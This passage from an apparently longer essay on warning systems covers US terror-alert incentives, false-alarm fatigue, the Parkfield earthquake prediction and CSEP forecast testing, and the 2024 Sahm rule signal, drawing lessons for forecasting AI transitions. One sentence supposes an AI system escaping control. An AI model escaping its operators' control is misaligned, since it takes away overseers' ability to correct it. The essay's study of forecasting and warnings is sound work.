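| Go to orange, or stay there | 20 | 2 (a false alarm) |
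| Go down from orange to yellow | 150 | 0 |

An attack is bad for the official even with a warning in force, but much worse without one. It is worst if the official has just lowered the level, because investigators will find a dated decision with the official's name on it. A false alarm leads only to some overtime and a little ridicule.

If the chance of an attack is *p*, the expected loss is 100*p* for staying at yellow, 20*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for raising the alert to orange, and 150*p* for lowering it.

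| Chance of attack | Stay at yellow | Orange | Go down to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

An official at yellow should move to orange once the chance of an attack passes 2.4%. If a false alarm cost 80 units instead of 2, that threshold would be 50%. An official already at orange should move down only when the chance falls below 1.5%. At 2%, the best choice is to keep the current level, so two officials with the same evidence could each have good reason to keep different colours. Even an honest official would therefore stay at orange when the risk is too low to justify moving there from yellow.

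The Heritage Foundation's *The Current Threat Level* gives an estimate that each orange alert cost the federal government $1 billion a week. Suppose a four-week alert costs $4 billion and would avert $20 billion of damage if an attack came. For the country, the alert pays for itself only if the chance of an attack is above 20%. Between 2.4% and 20%, it protects the official but costs the country more than it can expect to save.

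The same reasoning explains why the alert never dropped to blue or green. To go below yellow, a secretary would have had to announce that the risk was no longer "significant", which no agency could prove, and would have been blamed for any attack that followed. Yellow soon stopped meaning anything unusual. In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not justify searching every protester at a demonstration in Georgia, noting that the country had been at yellow for over two and a half years.

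### Expiry dates

In 2009 Janet Napolitano, then the secretary of homeland security, ordered a review of the colours. The task force split evenly on whether to keep them but agreed that the level rose more easily than it fell, writing in a summary reprinted by Security Debrief that "the escalators need to run both ways". It proposed cutting the five levels to three, with "guarded" as the lowest, and telling the public after each alert what had happened to the threat. It also proposed a "forcing mechanism" that would return any raised level to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up. When a member asked how this would work, the co-chair William Webster answered that "the burden is on those that want to keep it", according to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009).

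DHS replaced the colours in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has two alert levels, "elevated" for a credible threat and "imminent" for a specific one that is about to happen. Each alert has an end date. As Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)* explains, the secretary can extend, amend or cancel an alert before then if the threat or the information about it changes.

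Under the colour system, anyone who wanted to lower the level had to argue that the danger had passed, and a lack of evidence for an attack is weak proof that none is coming. An alert with an end date lapses unless someone gives a reason to extend it, so no official has to sign an order lowering it. In the payoff table, the loss assigned to an attack soon after the alert ends should fall from 150 towards 100, which shrinks the ratchet. An end date also gives the alert a warning window, which the forward-only AI Safety Clock lacks.

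The remedy has limits. After an attack, people would still ask why the secretary had let the alert lapse, so a nervous secretary might extend it on weak evidence. Officials can also move to a category that requires less proof. ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015) reports that in December 2015 DHS added a "bulletin" for developments and trends that do not meet the threshold for an alert. The first bulletin ran for six months, and DHS replaced it with another as it was about to expire.

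### What an alert can bring

Officials may gain from issuing alerts, as well as avoid blame. The sociologist Robb Willer compared 26 federal terrorism warnings between February 2001 and May 2004 with 131 Gallup polls. After a warning, President George W. Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points, allowing for the economy and other events that usually affect it. Approval of his handling of the economy rose too, although terrorism warnings have no obvious bearing on it. Willer took the warnings from *The Washington Post*, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004). At most five of them were rises in the national colour, because it rose only five times in that period, so the result is mostly about warnings in general.

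The size of the effect is uncertain. The March 2003 alert came days before the invasion of Iraq, and wars tend to raise a president's approval even without an alert. National and Michigan surveys from late 2001 to mid-2004 suggest that orange alerts made people more worried about another attack but did not change their view of the president. The reward also does not seem to last. Willer ran a follow-up experiment before the 2008 election. Based on earlier research, he expected terrorist threats to boost the Republican candidate, John McCain, but they did not.

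Even a small reward matters, because the loss from a false alarm is also small. If a false alarm brings the official one unit of support, the net loss falls from 2 to 1, and the probability above which orange is the better choice falls from 2.4% to 1.2%. With two units of support, orange is better at any probability above zero.

Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, described such pressure. In 2005 he said that some officials had at times been "really aggressive" about raising the level, and that his department had answered, "For that?" In his 2009 book *The Test of Our Times*, he wrote that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and Attorney General John Ashcroft had pressed him to raise it just before the presidential election of November 2004, and that the episode confirmed his decision to leave the government. Frances Townsend, Bush's homeland security adviser at the time and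 later the other co-chair of the 2009 review, denied that politics had played any part. Both accounts are consistent with the payoff table, since Rumsfeld and Ashcroft could have feared a miss without considering the election. But Ridge refused and the level did not change, so an official with the final say can resist such pressure.

By August 2004, about 40% of Americans thought the government raised the terrorism alert level at least partly for political reasons. A publisher who stands to gain from an alarm will face this suspicion even when the alarm is honest, and can answer it only with criteria set before the alarm.

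Money creates a similar incentive for states. A state that left a real target off the DHS list of sites that might need extra protection risked losing protection for it, whereas listing a trivial site risked only embarrassment. By July 2006 the list had 77,069 entries, including a petting zoo and a popcorn factory, and Indiana had 50% more entries than New York. DHS denied that anything was wrong with the list.

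### Pressures against warning

But ridicule can also make officials reluctant to raise a warning. The colours became a national joke, and John Kerry promised to abolish them if he won the 2004 election. Ridge conceded that they had invited "occasional derision". If ridicule and expense raise the penalty for a false alarm from 2 units to 20, the official in the table will not go to orange until the chance of an attack reaches 20%. That threshold would suit the $4 billion alert described above, but it would be far too high for a cheap precaution worth taking at 2%.

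Colombian officials faced this kind of pressure in 1985, when scientists warned that the volcano Nevado del Ruiz might erupt. The officials were reluctant to bear the cost of an evacuation that might prove unnecessary, and mudflows from the eruption killed more than 20,000 people. The prospect of blame after the event, by contrast, gives officials a reason to warn. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that the failure to warn at Nevado del Ruiz drew lasting criticism, whereas later observers judged the 1976–77 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although the feared eruption never came. But the costs of a false alarm are certain and immediate, and officials may give them more weight than blame they might never face.

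Businesses that lose money when the public is alarmed add to the pressure. During the orange alert of December 2003, the government advised Americans to keep their holiday travel plans. Kenneth Allen, who ran the non-profit Partnership for Public Warning, asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was credible and serious. The advice spared airlines and shops a bad season but made the warning harder to believe. At the time, Britain kept its threat levels from the public, partly to limit damage to the economy. AI companies have a similar interest in reassuring the public when they set the thresholds at which their own models count as dangerous.

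### When reputation rewards extremes

Forecasters outside government also have reputations to protect, which can push their forecasts towards the consensus or away from it. In *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen worked out when each happens.

In their first model, clients judge a forecaster's ability by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Suppose the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2%, and a forecaster has private data that point to 4%. If the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%. Clients who believe that forecast is honest will infer that the private data pointed to 4%. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and would look better informed if clients thought the data had pointed to 3%, which they would if the forecast were 2.5%. The forecaster therefore moves the forecast towards the consensus,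 which is a form of herding. Once clients expect this, they stop assuming that forecasts are honest, and forecasters can convey only a rough version of what they know.

In the other model, forecasters compete for a single prize, which is split among those who are right. Suppose twenty forecasters must say whether a disaster will happen this year, and its true probability is 5%. If nineteen have said no, the last one can also say no, for an expected 4.75% of the prize (a 95% chance of a twentieth), or say yes, for an expected 5% (a 5% chance of the whole prize). Saying yes pays slightly better on average, even though the forecaster thinks that answer is 95% likely to be wrong.

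An analyst whose employer compares each forecast with those of colleagues is likely to stay close to the consensus, while a commentator competing to be the one who foresaw the catastrophe may exaggerate. A bold warning from the commentator is therefore weaker evidence than the same warning from the analyst. Proper scoring rules remove both distortions if forecasters care only about their own expected score. If the organisers instead give one large prize for the best score, they again reward extreme forecasts.

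### Do false alarms wear out the audience?

An official who treats false alarms as nearly harmless assumes that people will respond just as well to the next alert. Responses to the colour alerts gave some reason to doubt this. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but not for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but stayed at yellow for later ones. In a 2003 poll, only 9% of respondents said they had changed their daily routine because of an alert.

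Shapiro and Cohen explain the decline with Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given month is 1%, and people think that the government would issue an alert before 90% of attacks and in 5% of quiet months. An alert then raises their estimate to 15%. If alerts without attacks convince them that the government issues alerts in 30% of quiet months, the next alert raises their estimate only to 3%. A police chief must also divide that figure among all the places that terrorists might attack, so an alert for one sector or city carries more weight. Even successful alerts can reduce trust, because an alert that prevents an attack looks to the public like a false alarm.

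Tornado warnings provide better data, because there are many of them and about three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compares US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter estimate that a fall in the national ratio over the period cut deaths by 4% to 11%. These effects are large, but they were inferred from casualties, without observing whether people took shelter.

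Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people, usually within a month of a tornado warning, about what they had done. The odds that a respondent had taken any protective action were about 18% lower in counties where the false-alarm ratio was ten points higher. Yet respondents had little idea of the ratio. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings were false in most areas. These ratings did not predict what respondents did, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that people count false alarms and lose faith in warnings. Perhaps local broadcasters and officials grow less insistent, or the counties differ in some way that the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the results.

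Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average ratio in these counties was about 87%, and for about 30% of respondents it was 100%. Because so many respondents lived in counties with ratios at or near 100%, the surveys could easily have missed an effect. Lim and colleagues also cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) in which fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance with winter weather warnings.

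The harm seems clearest where alarms are very frequent or the response is exhausting. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts to hospital staff, and 30 of them found mainly negative effects, including nurses who ignored or switched off alarms. *Behavioral Fatigue* describes people who died because they stayed at home after several needless evacuations. Some may have believed the last warning but been unable to face leaving again. AI warnings that call for an expensive pause would resemble evacuation warnings more than tornado warnings, where people need only spend a short time in a safe room.

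American tornado forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they now raise fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes, with no change in their underlying skill. By Simmons and Sutter's estimates, fewer false alarms save about as many lives as are lost to shorter notice. If Lim and colleagues are right that false alarms do little harm, the higher threshold is a mistake, because people have less time to take shelter and gain almost nothing.

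## Earthquake prediction at Parkfield and the testing centres that followed

In 1985 two American seismologists forecast, with 95% confidence, that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike near Parkfield, a village on California's San Andreas fault, before 1993. The earthquake did not come until September 2004. Because the forecast specified a place, size, deadline and probability, critics could work out which of its assumptions had failed. Seismologists later built testing centres that scored tens of thousands of forecasts under rules set beforehand.

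### Six earthquakes and a straight line

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the Parkfield section of the fault in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, Bakun and Lindh (1985) argued that these were repeats of one "characteristic" earthquake. The 1934 and 1966 shocks had the same epicentre, size and direction of rupture, and a magnitude 5.1 foreshock came 17 minutes before each. There was also a physical reason to expect regularity, because the fault creeps steadily northwest of Parkfield, which loads a stuck patch at a constant rate until the patch breaks.

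The intervals between the six earthquakes were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, and the last two break the pattern. Bakun and Lindh proposed that a foreshock had set off the 1934 earthquake a decade early and that the 1966 earthquake came on schedule, since the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are twice the usual interval. They left out 1934, fitted a straight line to the other five dates and extended it to predict the next earthquake in January 1988, with a 95% interval of 5.2 years on either side.

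Leaving out one earthquake made the forecast look much more precise. The same calculation with all six earthquakes gives early 1983, plus or minus nearly 17 years. Even that window would have closed around the end of 1999, almost five years before the next earthquake.

In a note at the end of their paper, Bakun and Lindh called the significance of the 95% figure "extremely limited" because it was based on so few data points. The note also gave two other figures for the chance of an earthquake by early 1993. A separate analysis of long-term probabilities gave 67%, and assuming that Parkfield earthquakes strike at random at their average rate gave 31%.

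The public heard the higher figures. In April 1985 the US Geological Survey (USGS), where both men worked, announced that national and state review panels had accepted the forecast (USGS 1985). *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* records that the national panel had never approved an earthquake prediction before. According to a later USGS account, the announcement put the probability at 90%, and California mailed a brochure about it to more than 122,000 households. The USGS and the state each spent $1 million on instruments for Parkfield. A confident date therefore helped the scientists who wanted the instruments, although the frank note is evidence against deliberate exaggeration.

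James Savage, a USGS colleague and the sharpest critic, wrote in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991) that a less contrived forecast would have given a probability of about 60%, plus or minus 20 points, for 1985 to 1993. The table gives the Brier score for each of the competing figures, and lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Chance of an earthquake before 1993 | Brier score after none came |
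|---|---|---|
| Bakun and Lindh, main text | 95% | 0.90 |
| USGS announcement | 90% | 0.81 |
| Bakun and Lindh, note | 67% | 0.45 |
| Savage | 60% | 0.36 |
| Random at the average rate | 31% | 0.10 |

When nothing happens, the lowest probability always gets the best score, so the ranking proves little. It is more useful to compare how likely the outcome was under each forecast. Quiet years were about 14 times as likely under the random forecast as under the 95% one (69% against 5%), but only about twice as likely as under the 67% one. The outcome was therefore strong evidence against the headline figure of 95%, but only weak evidence against the 67% given in the note.

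Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, also objected that the first part of the ten-year window had already passed without an earthquake by 1985, so the 95% should have applied only to the remaining dates, which would have put the deadline in October 1991. He further argued that an earthquake on time would not have vindicated the theory, because simpler explanations that kept the 1934 event would have accounted for it better. The ratios support this argument, since a success would have favoured the 95% forecast over the random one by only about three to one.

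### The review and the late earthquake

In 1992, as the deadline approached, the national panel asked a working group to review the forecast. In its USGS report, *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, the group conceded that the model was too simple. It wrote that Bakun and Lindh's original calculation, which allowed for scatter in the dates, should also have allowed for the chance that their model was wrong. It put the new probability at about 10% a year. The group denied that the experiment had failed, because the instruments were still in the most likely place in the United States to record a moderate earthquake. That is a reasonable defence of keeping the instruments there, but not of the predicted date.

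The earthquake struck on 28 September 2004. The table compares it with what seismologists had expected from the earlier earthquakes. It draws on *Comparison with the forecast*, a page from CISN, California's seismic monitoring network.

| Feature | Expected | What happened in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Before 1993, most likely around 1988 | Almost twelve years after the deadline |
| Size | About magnitude 6 | Magnitude 6.0 |
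| Stretch of fault | The section that broke in 1966 | The same section |
| Starting point | Northwest end | Southeast end |
| Direction of rupture | Towards the southeast | Towards the northwest |
| Foreshock | Magnitude 5.1, as in 1934 and 1966 | None |

The 2004 earthquake matched the predicted place and size, but anyone who expected the past to repeat itself would have predicted both. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, say that the earthquake was to be expected under a simple null hypothesis. They also call the prediction too vague in several respects. For example, if a magnitude 5.4 shock had struck in 1990, or a magnitude 6 on a neighbouring stretch of the fault, supporters and critics of the prediction would probably have argued about whether it counted.

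The working group's revised figure of 10% a year gives a 29% chance of waiting at least 11.7 years, so the earthquake was not unusually late. Researchers still dispute whether Parkfield earthquakes follow any kind of schedule. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) cites work by Bakun and others arguing that the timing may not be random, and Jackson and Kagan's reply that the regularity comes from choosing in advance which magnitudes to include. Jackson and Kagan add that newer versions of the characteristic model have more adjustable parameters, which makes them harder to falsify.

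The forecast did have large scientific benefits. Scientists had kept their instruments in place because they expected the earthquake, and Harris and Arrowsmith call the 2004 shock the best-recorded earthquake to date. None of the sensors showed a significant change beforehand, which was discouraging for anyone who hoped to give short-term warnings of earthquakes.

The USGS had also set up short-term alerts at Parkfield, with thresholds in millimetres of fault creep and sizes of small shocks. Only level A, the highest, led to a public warning. It meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. A magnitude 4.7 shock set off the first A alert in October 1992, and the Los Angeles Times' *Swarm of Quakes Triggers Alert in Central State* reported the second, in November 1993. Both were false alarms. If 37% was right, two in a row had a 40% chance of happening, so they are weak evidence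 against the figure. The USGS revised the alert probabilities anyway and published its reasons, which were a better formula, more small shocks in the background and the fact that the predicted date had passed without the earthquake. The alerts missed the 2004 earthquake because there were no warning signs for the instruments to detect.

### The Molchan diagram

Many earthquake predictions are alarms that specify a region and a period but no probability to score. Seismologists judge them with the Molchan diagram. Its horizontal axis is τ, the share of all the time and space under alarm, and its vertical axis is ν, the share of earthquakes that the alarms missed. A good method stays near the bottom left, where both shares are low.

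Suppose ten equally active regions are under observation for ten years, which makes 100 region-years, and five large earthquakes occur.

| Alarm strategy | Region-years under alarm | Earthquakes missed | τ | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Always on | 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| On at random | 20 | 4 on average | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| On when the method gives a signal | 20 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

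The first three strategies lie on the diagonal ν = 1 − τ, where alarms catch exactly the share of earthquakes that their coverage would catch by chance. Credit is the distance below that line. The always-on alarm catches all five earthquakes but covers every region-year, so its credit is zero, the same as for no alarm. The US aviation alert, which stayed at orange or above from 2006 to 2011, was also an always-on alarm. The last strategy catches three times as many earthquakes as expected by chance, but with only five earthquakes, random alarms covering a fifth of the region-years would do at least as well about 6% of the time.

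The example assumed that the regions are equally active. If they are not, a method can look skilful just by putting its alarms where earthquakes are common. Measuring τ with a reference model, usually a map of past earthquakes, corrects for this by weighting each region-year by the number of earthquakes it normally has. If the 20 region-years under alarm normally have 60% of all the earthquakes, τ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the point moves back to the diagonal and the method no longer looks skilful.

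Alarm methods have been tested publicly on predictions announced in advance. In 2004 a team led by Vladimir Keilis-Borok, a mathematical geophysicist at UCLA who had helped to develop the M8 alarm method, announced that a significant earthquake would strike an area of southeastern California by 5 September. The area included the Mojave Desert and the Imperial Valley. The state's evaluation council thought the method "appears to be a legitimate approach", according to *New method predicts earthquake in SoCal* (Lee, 2004). *Predicted California quake never occurs* (Lee, 2004) reported that no such earthquake came. The Parkfield earthquake struck 23 days after the alarm expired, well outside the area.

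One expired alarm does not refute a method that had some earlier successes. On the Molchan diagram, it increases τ without lowering ν. But the team had published the alarm's region and deadline beforehand, so they could not later count the Parkfield earthquake as a near hit.

### Forecasts that nobody can adjust

*How to quantify earthquake predictability?* (2026) describes the field's shift from debating whether earthquakes are predictable to measuring how predictable they are. In *Hypothesis Testing and Earthquake Prediction*, Jackson (1996) said that forecasters should state their probabilities for given times, places and magnitudes in advance, change nothing during the test, and compare the result with a null hypothesis about normal behaviour. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group of seismologists, made these requirements routine.

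*A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) explains how the Californian testing centre worked. Nine research groups gave the centre their models' code so that it could produce the forecasts itself. Its staff checked that the code gave the outputs its designers expected, ran it for weeks or months on a second machine, and then moved it to a third, where it ran every day without the designers. At midnight, each model used the same official earthquake catalogue to forecast the number of earthquakes in the next 24 hours in each of 391,782 cells. Each cell covered a 0.1-degree square on the map and a narrow band of magnitude, with the bands starting at 3.95. Nobody updated the models' parameters during the test.

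This procedure leaves little room for hindsight, whereas modellers running a retrospective test may already know the earthquakes they are trying to forecast. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) also describes an intermediate method, the pseudo-prospective test, in which a model uses only data up to a given date to forecast a later period that has already happened. The designers' knowledge of that period may still have influenced their choices. A forecast frozen before the events is therefore stronger evidence than an equally good fit to old data.

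Even CSEP had to make some decisions after the forecasts were issued. Serafini and colleagues found five cases in which a model had two different forecasts for the same day. They compared each with the forecasts for neighbouring days and, where neither looked better, kept the newer one. Five days among tens of thousands hardly matter, but if a single AI forecast had two versions, the choice between them could decide the result.

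### Counting earthquakes and locating them

CSEP's number test checks whether a model expected the right number of earthquakes. It has three steps:

1. Add up the expected numbers in all the cells.
2. Work out how far the actual count could stray from that total by chance. The usual assumption is a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events and has a variance equal to its mean.
3. Reject the forecast if the actual count lies outside the middle 95% of that range.

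*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to CSEP's frozen forecasts. The STEPJAVA model forecast about 254 earthquakes over roughly eight years. It passed because the 246 that occurred fell within the Poisson range of about 223 to 285. Another model forecast 678, with a range of about 627 to 729, and failed because only 579 occurred.

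Only two of the 21 main models passed this version. Earthquakes set off aftershocks, so they are not independent, and real counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. When Bayona and colleagues used a distribution with a larger variance, 20 of the 21 passed. The wider range is more realistic, but it also makes the test easier to pass. One of the models that passed had overestimated the number of earthquakes by about 44%.

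The likelihood test checks whether the earthquakes occurred in the cells where the model forecast them. If a cell has an expected number λ, the Poisson probability of *n* earthquakes there is e^(−λ)λⁿ/*n*!. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities over all the cells gives the log-likelihood of the real catalogue. The tester then uses the forecast to simulate thousands of catalogues and calculates the log-likelihood of each. If fewer than 5% of the simulated catalogues have a log-likelihood as low as the real one, the real earthquakes were too improbable under the model, and it fails.

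The original test was flawed because the log-likelihood depends on the number of earthquakes as well as their locations. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) replaced it with a conditional version, in which every simulated catalogue has the same number of earthquakes as the real one. Suppose a map has two cells and a model expects 90% of earthquakes in the first. If one earthquake occurs, in the second cell, 10% of simulated catalogues are as surprising as the real one, and the model passes. If two occur, both in the second cell, only 1% (0.1²) of simulated catalogues are as surprising, and the model fails.

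A space test does the same for locations alone, and a magnitude test for sizes alone. In Italy the space test was the most useful for finding weak points, while the magnitude test was largely uninformative. At the time, CSEP customarily rejected a model that failed any test. With four independent tests at the 5% level, a perfect model would fail at least one about 19% of the time, so the rules also need to specify the number of tests.

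### Beating a map of past earthquakes

A model can pass all these tests and still be useless, if a simpler one would have done as well. CSEP therefore compares models by information gain per earthquake. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) gives the formula for the gain of model A over model B at a single earthquake:

ln λ_A − ln λ_B − (N_A − N_B)/N

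λ_A and λ_B are the numbers that the models expected in the cell where the earthquake struck, N_A and N_B are their expected totals, and N is the number that occurred. Suppose A expected 0.02 in that cell and B expected 0.002. Taking logarithms, A gains 2.30. If A expected 110 earthquakes in all, B expected 100 and 100 occurred, A loses 0.10 for its excess and keeps 2.20.

Like the horizontal axis of the Molchan diagram, the last term penalises a forecast for raising the alarm everywhere. Doubling every number in an accurate reference model would gain ln 2, or 0.69, at each earthquake but lose 1 for the excess, a net loss of 0.31.

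Bayona and colleagues tested 27 models, which had issued 51,625 next-day forecasts between August 2007 and August 2018, against 597 earthquakes. Their reference was a fixed map of past seismicity, the best of its kind in California over 15 years. Of the 21 main models, 15 passed the space test. The best models clearly beat the map in most periods, and newer models tended to beat older ones. The gains, counted for each map cell in which earthquakes struck, were largest in 2009–2010, at about 5.85 for the top two models. That period included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake and its many aftershocks. During a 2012 earthquake swarm with no dominant main shock, the leading models' advantage over the map was not statistically significant.

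One model forecast earthquakes at several thousand times the rate its designers had reported, which suggests a fault in its code. Because the code was frozen, the fault remained for the whole test, but freezing it also prevented anyone from changing the model's record without disclosing it.

The models are mainly good at forecasting the earthquakes that follow a large one. On the days of the four large earthquakes that Bayona and colleagues singled out, including the magnitude 7.2, every model forecast too few earthquakes. The information gain does not show this weakness clearly, because hundreds of small aftershocks can outweigh one missed main shock. SCEC's *Potency-weighted scoring metrics for assessing CSEP Forecasts* (2025) notes that most measures in use weight all earthquakes equally, although the few largest matter most in practice.

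Researchers are still revising the tests. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) found that CSEP's standard test for comparing two models indicates that one is better more often than it should. The stored forecasts also serve as benchmarks for later models. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) ran the most advanced Californian model over the same decade and found that it improved on the older ones in most periods, though not always during swarms. Because that test was pseudo-prospective, its result needs more caution than those of the frozen models.

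### What does not carry over to AI

Someone forecasting AI transitions can register a forecast, freeze it and name a reference forecast, as CSEP does. But CSEP also depends on three features of earthquakes that AI transitions lack.

Earthquakes recur, though Parkfield had only seven of about magnitude 6 in 147 years. CSEP collected 597 earthquakes in eleven years by including all of California and lowering the threshold to magnitude 3.95. Small earthquakes are informative about large ones because earthquakes reliably become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude. AI forecasters could also count smaller incidents, but nobody has found a rule that connects their number to the chance of a catastrophe. The Californian models also performed best after an earthquake sequence had begun, whereas people who fear a sudden AI transition doubt that there will be an earlier incident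 to learn from.

Seismologists taking part in a test also accept the same earthquake catalogue, even though it has gaps, especially just after a large earthquake, when instruments miss many small ones. No catalogue of AI incidents is accepted in this way. Companies hold many of the records, and two honest investigators could disagree about whether an AI system escaped control or its operator made a mistake.

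A warning about AI can help prevent the event it forecasts, whereas an earthquake forecast does not affect the fault. The brochure that California mailed out in the 1980s prompted many people to prepare, which could reduce the damage from an earthquake but not its probability.

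## The Sahm recession rule and its 2024 signal

The Sahm rule is a warning indicator for US recessions, and its threshold is exact and public. It triggers when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest three-month average of the previous twelve months. It triggered in August 2024, when the government published the figures for July, but no recession followed.

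Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the US central bank, proposed the rule in 2019 as a trigger for government payments to households. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, she argued that the payments should go out early in a recession, without waiting for Congress to work out the details, so she needed a condition that officials could check every month. Economists and journalists soon used the rule to say that a recession had begun. Used that way, it has a precise threshold and data source, but no probability or warning window.

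### The July 2024 reading

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2024) put unemployment at 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%, from May to July 2023 (3.7%, 3.6% and 3.5%). The difference is 0.53 percentage points, matching the figure in Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*.

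Some commentators had announced the signal a month early because they compared the June average of 4.0% with the lowest single month, 3.5%, and got exactly 0.5. The blogger New Deal democrat (2024) pointed out in *Further on why the big increase in immigration* that the rule compares averages with averages. The correct reading for June was 0.43.

The rule's earlier record was very good. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), it had triggered by the fourth month of each of the nine recessions since 1960. It had also triggered in December 1959 and October 1969, a few months before recessions began, and in November 1976, when none was near. Sahm counted the 1959 signal as a false alarm, although a recession followed six months later. Nobody can show whether she was too strict, because the rule doesn't specify how soon a recession must follow a signal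 for it to count as correct.

### What Sahm said, and the labour force

Sahm doubted her own rule's signal. *Thinking About the Sahm Rule* (2024) cites a November 2023 article in which she explained why the rule could fail this time. The day before the July figures came out, an article reposted by Mesazona (2024) quoted her as saying that a recession by September or October was unlikely. When the rule triggered, she said that "this time really could be different" (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*). Three days later, as share prices plunged, she told Anstey (2024) that the country was not yet in recession but was uncomfortably close to one (*The U.S. is 'uncomfortably close' to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator*).

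Sahm was right that there was no recession, but she gave no probability. Her view also contradicted the rule's signal, so one of the two was bound to look right. They need separate scores, or Sahm could take credit for the rule if a recession came and for her doubts if it did not.

Her main explanation was growth in the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. Immigration had brought in many new job seekers. New entrants typically have higher unemployment than established workers, as Krugman explained in *Keep Sahm and carry on*, so the unemployment rate can rise without employers cutting jobs. Econbrowser's *Three Episodes of the Sahm Rule Triggered* (2024) found that in 2001 and 2008 the reading had crossed the threshold mainly because more people were unemployed rather than because the labour force had grown.

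The official figures only partly support this explanation. Between July 2023 and July 2024, the labour force grew by 1.32 million people and employment by 0.06 million, so labour force growth accounts for the whole 1.26 million rise in unemployment. But the Congressional Research Service, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data on why people were unemployed, attributed almost two-thirds of the rise to people who had lost jobs or finished temporary ones, and about a third to people entering or re-entering the labour force. Sahm herself said that some of the rise was ordinary unemployment.

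### What happened afterwards

The economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the second quarter of 2024, and unemployment stayed at 4.1% or 4.2% for the rest of the year. The rule's reading fell to 0.43 by October and 0.27 by February 2025, according to FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It rose back to 0.43 in Sahm's series for November 2025, then fell again. There is no reading for October 2025 because a lapse in government funding left no unemployment figure for that month, and the rule as Sahm wrote it does not cover missing data. By 30 November 2026 the reading was zero and unemployment was 4.1%, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no signals on Nov. 30* (2026).

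The yield curve, another well-known recession indicator, also gave a false alarm. It inverts when the interest rate on ten-year government bonds falls below the rate on two-year ones, usually because investors expect the central bank to cut rates. Inversions had come before most earlier US recessions. The curve was inverted from mid-2022 until about September 2024. Sahm had rejected such indicators in 2019 because they tend to give more false alarms.

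The yield curve is harder to score than the Sahm rule, because it warns of a future recession and its users don't agree on a deadline. A two-year deadline expired in mid-2024 if counted from the first day of the inversion, but in September 2026 if counted from the last. Someone who had not chosen the starting point in advance could have extended the deadline by more than two years.

### Data vintages

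The Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculates its seasonal adjustments every January and revises the previous five years of unemployment rates. Its *Revisions to seasonally adjusted national household survey labor force series* (2025) lowered the rate for July 2024 from 4.3% to 4.2%. The table compares the figures available in August 2024 with those in the Department of Labor's *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* as of April 2026.

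| | August 2024 vintage | April 2026 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| May, June, July 2023 | 3.7, 3.6, 3.5 | 3.6, 3.6, 3.5 |
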